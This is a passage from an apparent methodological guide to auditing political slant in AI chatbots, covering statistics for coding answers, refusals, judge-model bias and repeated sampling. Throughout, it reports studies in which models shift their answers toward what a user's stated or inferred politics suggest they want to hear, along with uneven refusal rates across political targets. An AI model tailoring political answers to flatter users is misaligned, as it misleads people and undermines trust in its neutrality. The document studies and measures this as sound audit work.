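Törnberg and Schimmel attribute these shifts to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and suggest that it also explains part of the ordinary left lean. A model given a multiple-choice political question may infer that an academic is asking and give the left-wing answer it predicts an academic would want.

To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% of the time for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unidentified asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

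The models may instead have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The answers about what the asker wants can't rule this out, because a model could predict what a Republican wants to hear and still be following an instruction. Another condition provides better evidence against this explanation. When the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answers also moved to the right, though by less, even though that claim contains nothing a model could mistake for a role to play.

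The 75% figure is weaker evidence about the ordinary left lean. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. A model given no information about the asker might also name the answer it would give itself, and 75% is close to the 70–77% of questions on which the models sided with Democrats anyway. The question is also worded as if the asker wants a particular answer. When the models instead rated the unnamed asker's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint.

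The models' left lean largely survived when the asker had no stated politics. On the same 30 questions, the researchers tried a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American". On a scale where 0 means answering exactly as Democrats do, the retiree and the ordinary American moved the models about 0.03 away from Democrats, and the student hardly moved them at all. The conservative Republican moved them 0.47. If the lean came mainly from an imagined left-wing academic, replacing the academic with these politically unlabeled askers should have removed much of it. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write a perfectly neutral one.

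### Room to move

The conservative cue may have had more effect than the progressive one only because the models already leaned left without a cue. Taking the middle of each range in the table, they sided with Democrats on 73.5% of questions at baseline, so that share could rise by at most 26.5 points but could fall by 73.5. The progressive cue raised it by 15.5 points and the conservative cue lowered it by 45, each about 60% of the maximum possible change.

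The paper's main measure leaves even less room for a progressive cue to show an effect. It is the distance a model's answers would have to move along the list of options to match those of a party's supporters. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favour a policy, and the model favours it every time. The model is then 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, and switching to "oppose" would reverse those distances. A conservative cue that switches the answer would therefore bring the model 0.4 closer to the Republicans, but a progressive cue can't bring it closer to the Democrats by switching the answer.

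Törnberg and Schimmel report that the average rightward shift was 8 times the leftward one (0.081 against 0.010). But when they collected three more answers to each question, the average leftward shift fell to 0.000, and dividing by a number that close to zero could give almost any ratio. An auditor should therefore publish the two shifts separately.

Models that leaned further left to begin with moved further right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80), which the paper also treats as a sign of accommodation. But the paper acknowledges that limited room to move would produce the same pattern. If the cue brings every model to roughly the same place, those that start further away move further. With six models, the 95% interval for this correlation is also wide, from about 0 to 0.98.

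Newer evidence suggests that a model that starts close to the middle can shift nearly equally toward liberal and conservative users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) scored answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 for users who revealed nothing, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives, which are shifts of 1.6 and 2.0 points.

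### Why six models can't give a p-value below 2/64

The rightward shift was larger than the leftward one in all six models. An auditor can use an *exact permutation test* to calculate how likely that agreement would be if the two cues were equally strong. For each model, the auditor subtracts the size of the leftward shift from the size of the rightward one. When the shifts are measured by each model's distance from Democrats, the differences are 0.10 for Claude, 0.21 for DeepSeek, 0.08 for GPT-4o, 0.21 for GPT-5, 0.09 for Gemini and 0.15 for Llama, and they average 0.14.

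If neither cue were stronger, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, all equally likely. The auditor calculates the average difference for every pattern and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one. Only the all-plus and all-minus patterns meet this condition, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64 = 0.031.

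With n models, the p-value can't be smaller than 2/2ⁿ, however large the differences are or however many answers each model gives. The minimum is 0.0625 for five models, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.031 for six and 0.002 for ten. With six models, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all six differences go in the same direction, as they did here. If GPT-4o's difference, the smallest of the six, had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 4/64 = 0.0625.

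Törnberg and Schimmel also report 0.031, but they tested a different quantity, the distance from Democrats under the conservative cue minus the distance under the progressive one. This total swing between the two askers would be positive even for a model that moved equally far in both directions. Their data support the claim of asymmetry, but testing it requires the differences calculated above.

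An auditor can draw a conclusion about a single model by flipping the signs of the differences for individual questions. Sixty questions have about a billion billion sign patterns, so software tries 10,000 at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses this method for other measurements, adds the observed pattern to the 10,000, so its p-value can't fall below 1/10,001. When only a few patterns exist, the paper relies mainly on whether the effect exceeds a size fixed in advance.

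### Labels, opinions and refusals

Real users seldom begin by stating their party. They more often express an opinion, and models can respond very differently to the two. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. All 13 moved towards the politics they associated with the group, but the models that responded most to the group tended to respond least to the opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 was among the most responsive to group labels, yet it moved away from the stated opinion. An audit that used only labels would have ranked these models very differently from one that used only opinions.

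The asker can also affect whether a model takes a position at all. In Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations, users revealed their views on a topic gradually, through small talk. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to users with other stated views, so 48 of the 65 positions it took were in answers to strong conservatives. As in the 2008 polls, an average of those positions depends heavily on which users received one.

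Models can also respond to political views that users never state. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 those of 45%. Participants found that the models' political explanations reflected their own views more when the models had access to their conversations, but only where the model had inferred those views correctly.

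### An audit inside 160 people's accounts

In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, Princeton researchers tested this kind of personalisation in ordinary ChatGPT accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 users installed a browser extension that sent questions from their accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, which were not told which answers used memory, rated the four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

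As in tests of wording, the repeats show how much answers differ by chance. Suppose the two answers with memory score −2 and −1, and the two without it score 0 and +1. Pairing each answer with memory with each one without it gives gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. But the two answers within each setting also differ by 1 point. Subtracting that noise baseline leaves 1 point for memory. An audit with one answer per setting would have attributed the whole gap to memory. Adding more users wouldn't have fixed this, because the gaps ignore direction, so random differences don't cancel out.

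After this subtraction, memory accounted for a difference of 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party (p < 0.05). Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an open endorsement, both with memory on. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) adds that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

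The researchers warn that these preliminary results may change as they refine the analysis. Some people's answers may also shift much more than the average of 0.1 points. For example, a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy received a neutral answer (0) without memory and a strongly pro-Democratic one (−3) with it, though the difference in a single pair like this could be largely due to chance. Switching memory off also doesn't make a user anonymous, because the model may still see a name, a rough location and details of past usage. The audit therefore measured the effect of the memory setting, which may be only part of the effect of personalisation.

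### Choosing and reporting the asker

The example target quantity from earlier covers "users who reveal nothing about themselves", a sensible main condition because any auditor can reproduce it. To test whether answers depend on the asker, the auditor should add at least three conditions: a left-wing asker, a right-wing asker described in matching words, and an asker who gives a personal detail but no politics, such as being retired. The last shows whether a personal detail alone changes the answers. An audit meant to reflect ordinary conversations also needs askers who state an opinion without labeling their politics. The auditor should ask every question under every condition, as in a paired split-ballot design, and word each cue in several ways, as with any other text that all the questions share.

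The report should give the slant and the refusal rate separately for each kind of user, because an average can hide differences between them. For GPT-5.5 on abortion, the scores for strong liberals and strong conservatives average 6.61, close to the 6.79 for users who revealed nothing, but neither group typically gets an answer near that score. If the claim is about all of a product's users, the auditor can weight the results for each kind of user by how common that kind is, and should publish the weights.

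System prompts need the same care, partly because they can change the slant, as the Washington Post's did. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona through the system prompt. The persona changed the models' starting positions considerably but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users then moved them. A company could therefore write a system prompt that makes the default answers neutral and still have a product that agrees with whoever is asking. The auditor should vary who seems to be asking while keeping the product's own system prompt in place, and publish the prompt's text or state that it is secret.

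Copying a system prompt into a developer connection (an API) may not reproduce the consumer product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface, with memory off. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, and adding published system prompts or changing other settings didn't reliably eliminate the difference. The tests didn't measure political slant, so the size of any political difference is unknown. Auditors should state which route they used and limit their claims to it unless they tested both.

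For a baseline measurement, the auditor should use new accounts with memory and custom instructions switched off, and list any user details the product may still receive. To support a claim about what real users read, the auditor needs real accounts and at least two answers per question under each memory setting. The answers are then clustered by user, so recruiting more users will usually improve the estimate more than asking the model more questions through each account.

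## How should the answers be coded, refusals included?

Most audits collect free text, so their results depend on how a person or a program turns each answer into numbers. Coding errors don't average out the way chance variation does. If a coder tends to mistake balanced answers for left-wing ones, collecting more answers will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be too far left.

### Separate codes for separate properties

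A coding scheme, or codebook, should record each property of an answer on its own. An audit of political slant could use these codes:

| Code | Values | A rule for borderline answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | none, partial, full | Changing the subject is a refusal, but a balanced answer to an open question isn't |
| Stance | left, right, neither, missing | Code the position the answer ends on, and use "missing" only for full refusals |
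| Left's arguments | absent, mentioned, developed | "Developed" requires a reason, not just a note that some people disagree |
| Right's arguments | absent, mentioned, developed | As above |
| Hedging | none, some, heavy | Count doubts about the answer's own position, not reports of other people's doubts |
| Criticism | absent, present | Code each person, party or government separately |

Coding only whether an answer presents both sides misses any preference for one of them, as the rerun of the Washington Post's test showed. If only the stance is coded, an answer that weighs both sides of the minimum wage debate before recommending a rise gets the same code as one that recommends a rise without mentioning drawbacks. Judges may also disagree about how to fit mixed answers into a single code. In the rerun, two judge models gave the same code to only 85% of answers. They mostly disagreed about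 answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which one judge often coded as presenting both sides.

Merging refusals with other codes can make an unhelpful model look fair. In *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), seven models analysed imaginary international crimes, each in two versions that swapped the aggressor and the victim. A judge model scored how differently the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest, 4.96, which fell to 3.56 without the pairs that contained refusals. In 22.3% of its pairs, it rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the events factually wrong. The judge coded refusals and premise rejections separately, which let Abboud and colleagues trace the scores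 to these causes.

A broad definition of refusal causes a different problem, because it can count balanced answers as refusals. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for criticism of governments and for yes-or-no opinions about them. It counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides roughly equal weight without a final yes or no, or if it supplied a protest flyer that was neutral or full of praise. That makes sense for a study of whether models do exactly what users ask, but the published refusal rates don't show how often a model declined to answer and how often it gave a balanced answer.

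### Writing the codebook and measuring agreement

Two people should be able to apply the codebook separately and reach the same codes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 tasks from published political science, with 100 texts each. Three doctoral students coded every text without discussing it. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a text contained negative campaigning, but no better than chance on whether it used emotive rhetoric. In an audit, coding whether an answer hedges is likely to be more like coding emotive rhetoric.

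The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Say two coders each mark 50 of 100 answers as refusals and disagree on 10 answers. By chance they would disagree on about half, so α = 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If each marks only 10 answers as refusals and they still disagree on 10, the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and α drops to 0.44, even though they agree on 90% of answers in both cases. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in four tasks with few positive labels, where coders agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha stayed below 0.45. An auditor should therefore publish alpha, the raw agreement and the share of answers in each category.

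If alpha is low, the codebook may be unclear. For one task, the team added clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had already read the texts once, which may have helped, but most of the recent language models also agreed more with the students under the new codebook. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex.

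Agreement also depends on which answers the coders see. *Poli-Bias* compared the codes of two human annotators and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 pairs, half chosen at random and half because they had produced the most disagreement. Across all 50, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.75 on a weighted kappa, a similar measure that treats near misses as smaller errors, and the judge agreed with them at 0.50. On the random half, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. Hard cases are useful for improving a codebook, but an auditor needs a random sample to estimate how often the coding is wrong.

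### Using a language model as the coder

Judge models can now code many political texts about as consistently as people. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and the alpha between each model and the students was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. The texts that were hard for the students were also hard for the models. Paid online workers agreed with the students less than the models did. But the students had no training or practice round, so a trained team might have set a higher standard.

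Whoever codes the answers should not see the name of the model under test, the form of the question or the apparent asker, because knowing where an answer came from can bias the coding. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which human coders rated statements more positively when they were attributed to the Greens and more negatively when they were attributed to the far-right FPÖ. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias in models that were told a text came from a particular language model or from a person of a particular nationality. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT accounts, each judge saw all four answers to a question together, in random order.

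Hiding party names is harder, because the policies often reveal the party. An auditor can at least test whether the names affect the scores by masking them in some answers and recoding those answers. When Abboud and colleagues masked the countries, Claude's new scores correlated at 0.97 with its original ones. When Claude rescored the unmasked answers, the correlation was 0.99.

The judge's prompt can bias it too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples that show a judge how to grade. When three quarters of the examples were labeled "accept", the judge accepted 86% of 200 answers, while human consensus accepted only 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. When three quarters were labeled "reject", it accepted 58%, close to the human figure. The paper tried only one set of each kind per dataset, so it is uncertain whether using mostly "reject"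 examples is harmless. An auditor should balance the examples across labels, and across political sides within each label.

Judges that compare two answers should compare them in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges.

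### Do judge models have a slant of their own?

Judges are good at telling left from right but much less reliable at identifying the middle. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), six judges from six companies labeled answer options as left-wing or right-wing, and their labels showed 92% agreement.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, which xAI's Grok wrote. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, with Grok and Mistral in between, so the share of neutral texts that an audit reports can depend heavily on the judge. Yet all four judges, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Comparisons made by a single judge are therefore safer than absolute rates, though the size of the gap still varied, from 4 percentage points for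 Grok to 20 for Claude. The study had no human ratings to show which judge was most accurate.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides more direct evidence of slant. It gave three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer as controls. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), these averaged +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, so the judges placed the answer written to be balanced noticeably left of zero. Seven of the eight models under test averaged between +25 and +39. If the same offset applied to all their answers, their true scores would be about +9 to +23, still left of centre but much less so. This adjustment is rough because it rests on a single balanced answer, which may itself have leaned left.

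The judges in that study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but high agreement can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Adding judges doesn't help much with such errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes* tested panels of copies of one model and found that assuming independence typically misjudged their accuracy by 8 or 9 points. Judges from different developers are a better choice, and the answers they disagree on are good candidates for human review. The auditor still needs human codes for a random sample that includes answers on which the judges agree.

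That sample also allows a direct test for one-sided errors. Suppose two human coders, one from each political side, agree on codes for 400 random answers, and the judge gets 40 of them wrong. If 20 errors move the score one point left and 20 move it one point right, the average slant is unaffected. If 32 move it left and 8 move it right, the judge shifts the average (32 − 8) / 400 = 0.06 points to the left, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.09. Accuracy doesn't reveal the difference, because it is 90% in both cases. Correlation can also miss one-sided errors, since a judge that scored every answer one point too far left would correlate perfectly with the human codes. The correlation of 0.626 that Fu and colleagues report between their three judges and three human coders, on a deliberately difficult set, therefore doesn't rule out such errors.

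### Correcting a rate for coding errors

The Oversight Board shows how to publish an automatic coder's errors. It refined its coders on 1,090 human-coded answers, then tested them on 390 others. Two reviewers coded each test answer without seeing the other's code or the machine's, and agreement between the reviewers was high (alpha = 0.964).

| Human code | Machine: refusal | Machine: compliance |
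|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 201 | 5 |
| Compliance | 5 | 179 |

The *sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that the machine caught, 201/206 = 0.976. The *specificity* is the share of real compliances that it recognised, 179/184 = 0.973. If the true refusal rate is θ, the machine will report

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for judge models:

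θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For requests to criticise governments, the Board reported refusal rates of 14% for countries that permit such criticism and 34% for countries that punish it. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (0.14 − 0.027) / 0.949 = 12% and (0.34 − 0.027) / 0.949 = 33%, which widens the gap slightly, from 20 to 21 points. The correction makes little difference when the judge is accurate, but a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would produce an observed rate of 30% even if the true rate were zero.

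The error rates are themselves estimates, which widens the interval. With n machine-coded answers, and m₁ refusals and m₀ compliances in the human-coded test set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ) / (sens + spec − 1)²

For the 14% figure, n is about 2,000. If the error rates were known exactly and all the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 10.3% to 13.5%. Including the uncertainty in the error rates widens it to 9.2% to 14.6%. Even an unlimited number of machine-coded answers would leave a margin of 2.2 points either way, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the specificity. To narrow the interval, the auditor should have people code more compliances. (Answers to the same question also cluster, so a real audit should replace p(1 − p)/n with the clustered variance.)

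The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model and kind of request. The Board's test set pooled ten models and seven kinds of request, so the 12% and 33% hold only if the pooled rates apply to flyers and satirical poems about both groups of countries. This assumption can fail badly when an audit compares models. Suppose two models each refuse 20% of requests, but the second hedges so much that the judge mistakes 10% of its compliant answers for refusals, compared with 3% for the first. If the judge catches 97% of refusals from both models, correcting both refusal rates with the first model's error rates gives 20% and 26%, even though the true rates are equal.

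*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for another's, where 1 is no better than guessing. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. An auditor should therefore have people code a sample of answers from every model being compared.

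### Combining many machine codes with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects an average without estimating sensitivity and specificity, so it also works for scores from −1 to +1. The judge codes every answer, people code a random sample of the same answers, and the estimate is

human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average in the sample)

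The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance. It is close to 1 for a good judge. If the judge's codes have little to do with the human ones, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human codes.

The judge whose errors added 6 points of leftward slant has an average score of −0.10 across 6,000 answers, or 10 points to the left. In the sample of 400, its average is −0.11 and the human average is −0.05. With λ = 1, the estimate is −0.05 + (−0.10 + 0.11) = −0.04, so more than half of the apparent slant came from the judge. If the scores have a variance of 0.20 and the answers are independent, the standard error is 0.017. Human coders alone would need to code about 730 answers to match that precision.

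Prediction-powered inference requires the human-coded answers to be a random sample of the audit's own answers. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when they come from elsewhere, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference performed better when the judge was poor. An auditor can nearly always draw the required sample, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful for correcting published rates when only an error table is available.

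### Refusals as missing stances

A refusal gives the auditor no stance to code. Many audits drop refusals and calculate percentages from the remaining answers, which assumes that the refused answers would have split the same way.

The ten models in the Oversight Board's study refused 41% of requests for an opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the remaining answers were favourable to the government or leader in question. Favourable answers then make up 0.59 × 0.60 = 35% of the total. If every refused answer would have been unfavourable, the share stays at 35%. If every one would have been favourable, it rises to 35% + 41% = 76%. In general, with a refusal rate r and a favourable share f among the rest:

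lowest possible share = (1 − r) × f

highest possible share = (1 − r) × f + r

The distance between these bounds is the refusal rate, so collecting more answers doesn't bring them closer together. Sampling error comes on top.

Bounds of 35% and 76% don't show whether a majority of answers would have been favourable without refusals. With a refusal rate of 5%, the bounds would be 57% and 62%, so a majority would be favourable however the model would have answered the questions it refused. When 60% of the answers given are favourable, this holds for any refusal rate below about 17%. Bounds can also show which of two parties gets more favourable answers. If the favourable share is between 63% and 73% for one party and between 32% and 52% for another, the first party is ahead by at least 11 points.

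The separate codes from the start of this section can narrow the bounds. The Board's 41% includes balanced answers, but the coder can see that these favour neither side, so their stance isn't missing. If 15 of the 41 points were balanced answers, only 26 points would be unknown, and the highest possible share would fall from 76% to 61%. Nakamura and colleagues use the same arithmetic for texts that careful coders could classify either way. If 30% of answers clearly criticise a government and another 10% arguably do, the rate of criticism is between 30% and 40%.

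Dropping refusals and pooling the remaining answers also gives less weight to the questions a model refuses more often. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time on half the questions, and 90% of its remaining answers to them are favourable. On the other half, it refuses 2% of the time, and 50% of its remaining answers are favourable. The overall refusal rate is again 41%. Pooling all the remaining answers gives a favourable share of 57%, but weighting the questions equally gives 70%. The second figure uses the target quantity's weights, but it still assumes that refused answers to a question resemble the others. A forced-choice follow-up can provide some evidence about that assumption, though pressing a model to choose may change its stance.

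### When the refusal is the outcome

Bounds cover what a model might have said had it not refused. They matter if a company plans to use the model in software that requires a choice, or if the claim concerns the model's underlying lean. An audit of what users receive doesn't need them. The sample target quantity from earlier counts a refusal as taking neither side, so a refusal scores 0 and isn't missing data.

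In tests of equal help, a refusal is often the most important result. If a model refuses 20% of requests for jokes about Democrats and 5% of the same requests about Republicans, the 15-point gap is direct evidence of unequal treatment, and the auditor doesn't need to guess what the missing jokes would have said. In their comparison of countries, Abboud and colleagues count a refusal as a difference in treatment only when the model refuses one version of a scenario but not the other. A model could get a perfect score under this rule by refusing everything, so the auditor should publish each side's refusal rate next to the slant score.

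## How should an audit report criticism that appears in only some answers?

Suppose two models each answer 60 questions about a government's record several times. Model A criticises the government every time on 30 of the questions and never on the other 30, while model B does so about half the time on every question. Both average 50%, but someone who gets an uncritical answer from model A will get one every time they repeat the question, while someone using model B may get a critical answer by asking again. Model A may also be avoiding criticism on certain subjects, such as the treatment of journalists, which its average would not show.

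The average is also less certain for model A. If the audit collects five answers to each question and treats the questions as a sample from a wider set, the standard error is 6.5 points for model A and 2.9 for model B.

The auditor should therefore publish the rate of criticism for each question, or at least the number of questions that drew criticism in none of the five answers, in one, in two, and so on. With so few answers per question, these raw counts look more spread out than the true rates. On about four of the 60 questions, even model B will by chance criticise the government in all five answers or in none.

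### A model for the spread

The *beta-binomial* model separates real differences between questions from this kind of chance. It assumes that each question has its own true rate of criticism, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each answer to the question then contains criticism with that probability, independently of the other answers. The probability of x critical answers out of n is

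P(x) = C(n, x) × B(x + α, n − x + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x answers from n, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. The average rate is α / (α + β). The intraclass correlation is 1 / (α + β + 1). Small values of α and β put most questions near 0% or 100%, and large values put most of them near the average.

The table shows how often each count would occur in five answers if the average rate were 50%.

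| True rates across questions | 0 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0% or 100% (model A) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mostly near 0% or 100% (α = β = 0.5) | 25% | 14% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 25% |
| Evenly spread (α = β = 1) | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% on every question (model B) | 3% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |

To fit the model, the auditor can start from the between-question variance, estimated as in the pilot described earlier. If the average rate is 0.30 and the between-question variance is 0.07, the intraclass correlation is 0.07 / (0.30 × 0.70) = 1/3, so α + β = 2, with α = 0.6 and β = 1.4. The auditor can instead use software to find the values that make the observed counts most likely, as *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does for 57 maths problems.

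The fitted curve also improves the estimate for each question. If x of a question's n answers are critical, its estimated rate of criticism is (α + x) / (α + β + n). With the values above, a question with no criticism in five answers gets an estimate of 9% instead of 0%, and a question with criticism in all five gets 80% instead of 100%.

The assumption that repeated answers are independent seems reasonable. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined 500 maths problems that a small model had answered 256 times in each of five sessions. After allowing for chance, they found that a problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. Political answers could behave differently, and an update to the audited model partway through an audit would certainly break the assumption.

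The beta curve may also fit badly, for example if the model never criticises the government on some questions. The auditor should then add a separate group of questions with a rate of exactly zero. Comparing the fitted counts with the observed ones will reveal a poor fit. A stricter check is to predict results for questions left out of the fitting, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) does with 1,387 reasoning questions.

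### What five answers can show

Five answers to a question are too few to estimate precisely how often the model's answers to it contain criticism. An *exact interval* (or Clopper–Pearson interval) excludes only true rates that would make the observed count very unlikely. If all five answers contain criticism, the lower limit is the rate p at which this would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives 48%.

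| Critical answers out of five | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 48% to 100% |

If a model criticises a government in all five sampled answers, or in none of them, its true rate of criticism might still be about half.

Five answers about each government are enough to detect an extreme difference. Suppose a model criticises one government in all five answers and another in none. Five critical answers can be distributed among ten in 252 ways, and only two of those put all five under the same government, so the p-value is 2/252 = 0.008. But if the counts of critical answers are four and one, the p-value is 0.21, and the difference could easily be chance.

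Estimating how often criticism appears in answers to one question, to within 10 percentage points either way, can take about 96 answers. Few audits can collect that many for every question, so most should describe the spread of rates across questions, which needs only a few answers to each, and make claims about single questions only for a handful chosen in advance.

### When no answer contains criticism

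A model that criticises a government 10% of the time will not do so in any of five answers 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For a true rate p, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one critical answer is

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up.

| True rate | Chance that five answers miss it | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
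| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper bound when no criticism turns up. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, after n answers without criticism the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty such answers put the bound at 10%, and 300 put it at 1%. The shortcut works well from about 30 answers. At five it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%. (That is lower than the 52% in the earlier table because this bound allows for error in one direction only.)

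The upper bound on the rate of criticism depends on which questions the claim covers. Suppose an auditor asks 60 questions five times each and finds no criticism in the 300 answers. The average rate over those 60 questions is below about 3/300, or 1%. If the questions are a random sample from a wider set, the bound for the wider set is 3/60, or 5%, because the model may always or never criticise the government on a given question, in which case repeats add no information. For any one of the 60 questions, the bound is 45%, because it rests on only five answers.

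### "The model criticises X"

A screenshot of one critical answer shows that the model can criticise X. It doesn't justify the sentence "The model criticises X", which most readers will take to mean that it usually does. If that was the only critical answer in 100, the exact 95% interval for the true rate of criticism is 0.03% to 5.4%. Readers usually can't tell how many other answers the person who took the screenshot discarded.

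An auditor who keeps asking until criticism appears and then stops will tend to overstate how often it appears, even if they count every answer. If the true rate is 10%, a search that ends at the first answer gives an apparent rate of 100%, and one that ends at the fifth gives 20%. Over many such searches, the apparent rates average 26%. The auditor should fix the number of answers in advance and report all of them.

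News reports can also turn counts into flat statements. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press story about the Oversight Board's study, Tang (2026) wrote that Claude "would oblige" a request for a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but declined for the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all five answers for each leader, but the true rates could be as low as 48%. "Claude" was also too broad a term, because another Claude model in the study, Opus 4.1, refused nearly half of all requests for critical material about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States.

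### "At least once in *k* answers"

Sometimes a single occurrence is what matters. If a company promises that its model never insults a head of state, one insult breaks the promise. A user who can press a "retry" button may care only whether criticism appears in one of several attempts. For such cases, the right measure is the probability of at least one critical answer in k, averaged over the questions:

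average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the rate for each question. At k = 5, this is 50% for model A and 97% for model B, so the measure separates two models that the ordinary average can't.

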